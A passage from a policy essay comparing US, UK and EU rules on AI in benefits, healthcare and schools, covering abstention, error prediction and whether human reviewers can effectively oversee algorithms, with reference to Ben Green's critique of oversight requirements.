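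The memorandum binds federal agencies, but not the state and city offices that handle many benefits claims. It requires agencies, where practicable, to have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. It does not require a system to abstain, but an agency could meet the fail-safe requirement by sending doubtful cases to a caseworker. Tests before deployment could show which kinds of cases the system gets wrong, but an agency does not have to predict individual errors.

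A chatbot that only gives information may fall outside the high-impact rules, because no official bases a decision on its output. People may still act on its replies, for example when a parent asks America.gov about a newborn's vaccine.

An American presidential order of July 2025 on "woke AI" sets principles for language models that federal agencies buy, including that a model should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The budget office told agencies in December 2025 to put the principles into their contracts. This principle is closer to what Kalai and colleagues want than the rules on human oversight are, but the order sets no error rate or scoring method. It also does not specify which sources are reliable, the same problem that arose with America.gov's answers on vaccines.

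A US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided it does not analyse medical images or certain other signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

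Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration revised in January 2026 explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, although the law it interprets is. The agency recommends that developers describe the data and logic behind the software's recommendations and point out missing or unexpected patient information. Following this advice would help in the earlier example, where a dose request omitted the child's weight. The guidance does not require the software to abstain or to predict its errors.

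The revision also relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer several options to qualify. The Oxford participants had trouble acting on a list of options. A single recommendation is easier to act on, but it gives a hurried doctor fewer alternatives to consider.

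### Safety standards for English schools

The UK's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and revised them as product safety standards a year later. The standards are for schools and the companies that supply them. They are not law in themselves, but some overlap with legal duties on data protection and child safety.

Many of the standards concern harmful content, privacy and security. Products should filter unsuitable material and alert school staff to worrying use, and suppliers should test new versions before release. Responding to these alerts does not involve checking whether the tutor explained a topic such as fractions correctly. The standards do not require a product to abstain when it lacks an answer or to predict which of its answers will be wrong.

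The 2026 version also addresses pupils' cognitive development. It favours giving information in steps, so that a pupil gets a hint and has to think before seeing the full solution. The Turkish experiment supports this design as a way to avoid harm, though pupils who used its AI tutor scored no better on tests than those who practised without AI.

| | Does it bind? | Abstention | Error prediction | Human reviewer |
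|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Accuracy and known weaknesses, but no forecast for each answer | Required, with suitable design and training |
| US budget office memorandum | Yes, for federal agencies | Not required; fail-safe where practicable | Testing and monitoring, but no forecast for each answer | Required |
| FDA guidance | No, but it interprets a binding law | Not required | Not required | Must be able to review the basis for advice if the software is to be exempt |
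| UK school standards | No | Not required | Product testing only | Alerts to staff about harmful use |

### Whether people can do the oversight

All of these rules except the school standards rely heavily on a person to check the system's output. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they have little basis in evidence, because the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably catch algorithms' errors and biases.

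Green also argues that such rules can make matters worse. If officials assume that a reviewer will catch the errors, they may adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the supplier and the officials who chose the tool can blame the reviewer. For example, a benefits office might discipline a caseworker for approving a wrong refusal even though it gave her no time to read the file, in which case the oversight requirement protects the people who bought the tool more than the claimant.

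Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that any proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and agencies could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The best reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee algorithms isn't fixed, because it depends on working arrangements that an organization can design and test. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching, and the lung pathology program rarely misled pathologists when it was wrong. Green wrote before language models were widely used in offices, and results like these show that a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms would be too strong.

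They do not justify a rule that merely requires a reviewer. Penda's managers knew that clinicians were ignoring alerts only because they measured it, and most offices do not. The reply therefore supports Green's demand for evidence, though it gives more reason for hope about what the evidence might show.

The American memorandum does fairly well by this standard. An agency has to test a system before it affects anyone, and could include caseworkers in the test and count the errors they miss. But the memorandum does not specify this measurement, so an agency could test the model alone and assume caseworkers will catch its errors.

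Green's criticism applies more strongly to the FDA's exemption. Software can be exempt from device regulation partly because a doctor can review its advice, but the developer doesn't have to show the agency beforehand that doctors catch its mistakes. Explaining the logic behind a recommendation is useful, but it can also make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. Under this requirement, a regulator could ask a provider to plant errors in a system's output and measure how many the intended reviewers catch in the time they would normally have. However, the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in education and public benefits assess their own compliance without an outside body. A provider could claim that oversight is effective without running such a test, and the claim might go unchallenged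 until an authority investigated.
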